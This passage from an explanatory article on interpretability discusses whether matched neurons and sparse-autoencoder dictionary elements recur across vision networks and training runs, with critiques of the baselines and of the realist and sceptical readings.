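The researchers also used the matches to edit images. They searched for a version of an image in which a matched neuron in the generator was less active. In one case the beer disappeared from a glass, and in another the food disappeared from a plate. These selected examples suggest that some matched neurons are closely tied to one thing.

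But two networks can also share a mistake. For one image, a neuron in a generator and a neuron in another network both responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible. The researchers give this as an example of a spurious correlation. The two neurons match, but "tongue" is the wrong description of what they detect.

#### How many matches would chance produce?

The matching rule has no minimum correlation, so it always produces at least one match. Even between two sets of meaningless neurons, the two neurons with the highest correlation will be each other's best match. The number of matches should therefore be compared with a baseline.

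Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version of the rule to vision transformers with up to 5 billion parameters. In this version, two neurons match only if each is the other's single best match. The same procedure found very few matches in untrained networks, which have random numbers in place of learned ones, and the number of matches did not grow systematically with network size. This is strong evidence that the matches in trained networks come from training.

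In trained networks, the number of shared neurons grew in proportion to N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. When N increases 15-fold, from 40,000 to 600,000, the number of shared neurons grows by a factor of about 4 to 7, so their share of all neurons falls to between 26% and 44% of what it was. The curves fit the data closely, but some are based on only three network sizes, and DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, showed no clear trend.

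Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a model in which a network has limited capacity for giving patterns clean neurons of their own, and the r-th most important pattern has importance r^−β, with β above 1. The best allocation gives clean neurons to a number of patterns proportional to N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. If β is 2, a network needs four times as many neurons to give twice as many patterns their own. The other patterns stay in superposition, blended in ways that differ between networks.

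If this is right, a neuron with no match in another network may still be meaningful. Both networks could detect cat legs, but their neurons for cat legs wouldn't match if one also responded to car fronts and the other to table legs.

The matched neurons were also more likely to respond to a single thing, and the difference grew with the size of the network. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged this from the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly, shown with heat maps. To check its judgement, the researchers had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Recurrence and selectivity therefore seem to go together, but the test has the common weakness of using only the strongest images to judge selectivity. Whether a neuron responds to a single thing also depends on how broad a concept may be. As the researchers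 note, a neuron for cats and dogs detects one thing if "mammal" counts as a concept.

### Do the same dictionary elements return?

If patterns are spread over different combinations of neurons, a learned dictionary should find them more reliably than a search for matching neurons. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Archetypal SAE* by training a dictionary four times on the same activations from one network, changing only the random starting point.

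To compare two runs, they paired each element of one dictionary with an element of the other so that the average cosine between partners was as high as possible. Identical dictionaries would score 1. Two sets of random directions would score only about 0.1 in a space of this size. The table gives the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 elements:

| Method | Average match between runs | Variation in activations explained |
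|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, basic version | 0.71 | 84% |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK version | 0.54 | 90% |
| Matrix factorisation, two variants | 0.93 and 0.93 | 67% and 55% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89% |

TopK autoencoders allow only a fixed number of elements to be active at once. Fel and colleagues' score of about 0.5 for them is an average, so it doesn't show how many concepts return in another run. They read it as meaning, roughly, that half of the concepts return and the other half are new, but the score would be the same if every element came back about 57 degrees away from its old direction, in which case none would really have returned. In one example, the second most important element for "rabbit" had a cosine of 0.58 with its closest match in the other run.

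The team's own method, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder, requires each element to stay close to a weighted average of real activations. To make this practical, the program summarises the activations as 32,000 cluster centres and builds the elements from those. The method produces much more stable dictionaries with almost no loss of accuracy.

However, some of that stability may come from how the runs were started. In the published outline of the code, every element starts at one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order. If the four runs used the same centres, they also started from the same dictionary. A program that always returned the same 2,000 photographs would also score a perfect 1, so evidence beyond stability is needed to tie the elements to the network.

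Fel and colleagues ran two tests of this kind. In the first, they compared the elements with the directions that a network's final step uses to score each class. The network certainly uses those directions, so a close match is good evidence. For ResNet50, the best match for each class scored between 0.23 and 0.33 on average with TopK dictionaries of various sizes, and up to 0.62 with the archetypal method.

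In the second test, they made collages of four objects from a known set, such as different gems, and gave the dictionary as many elements as the set had objects. They then checked whether each object had an element that was active only when the object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal method's accuracy was about 94%, against 81% for TopK. The 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because with sets of 9 to 20 objects, a program that always answers "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time.

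Sparse autoencoders also need the control that Dravid and colleagues used for neurons. A dictionary trained on a random network might still produce recognisable elements, because photographs contain regular patterns and even a random network preserves some of them. Such elements would reflect the photographs rather than anything the network had learned.

### Structure in the network, or shared images and shared taste?

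There are two ways to read this agreement. On the realist reading, people and programs arrive at similar concepts because they describe the same structure in the network. *Rosetta Neurons* goes further and suggests that some concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world", so that different networks learn them whatever their task. On the sceptical reading, people and programs agree because they work from the same photographs and favour the same kinds of category, especially objects and their parts.

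The untrained networks are the best evidence against a simple version of the sceptical reading. They processed the same images as the trained networks, and the researchers applied the same matching rule but found hardly any matches. So shared images are not enough to produce agreement between networks. Shared labels can't be the whole explanation either, because several of the matched networks learned without labels.

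The networks may agree because they learned from the same photographs. Six of the eight models in the 2023 study learned from ImageNet, so a neuron for dog snouts may recur because ImageNet has many pictures of dogs. The concept would still be a real part of these networks, but not one that every vision system would need.

CLIP offers a partial test because it learned from captioned web pictures instead of ImageNet. The 2023 team used matched neurons to help a generator reproduce 5,000 photographs. Matches with CLIP improved the copies about as much as matches with a network trained on ImageNet. On a standard measure of similarity to the original, the score rose from 13.99 decibels to 15.20 with CLIP and 15.06 with the ImageNet network. The shared neurons are therefore not specific to ImageNet, but they could still be specific to photographs, which people usually frame with an object in the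 middle.

Sparse autoencoders can find different concepts each time they are run on the same network. This counts against a strong form of realism, in which a network contains one definite list of concepts. But the method may simply be poor at recovering such a list, or the network's activations may allow several equally good descriptions, as the bird photographs did for the annotators.

A shared bias towards objects is harder to rule out. The archetypal method found some concepts that few people would think to look for, such as one for dogs' shadows and one that responds to barbers but not to their clients. But the researchers picked these examples from 16,000 elements because they found them interesting. The formal tests also favour objects, since one compares elements with ImageNet's classes and the other is based on identifying the objects in a collage.

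The sceptical reading is still a serious possibility for the neuron groups that crowd workers judged. The software, the workers and, to a large extent, the curators all judge neurons by the photographs that activate them most strongly. Their agreement is therefore closer to one observation of the photographs than to three independent observations of the network.
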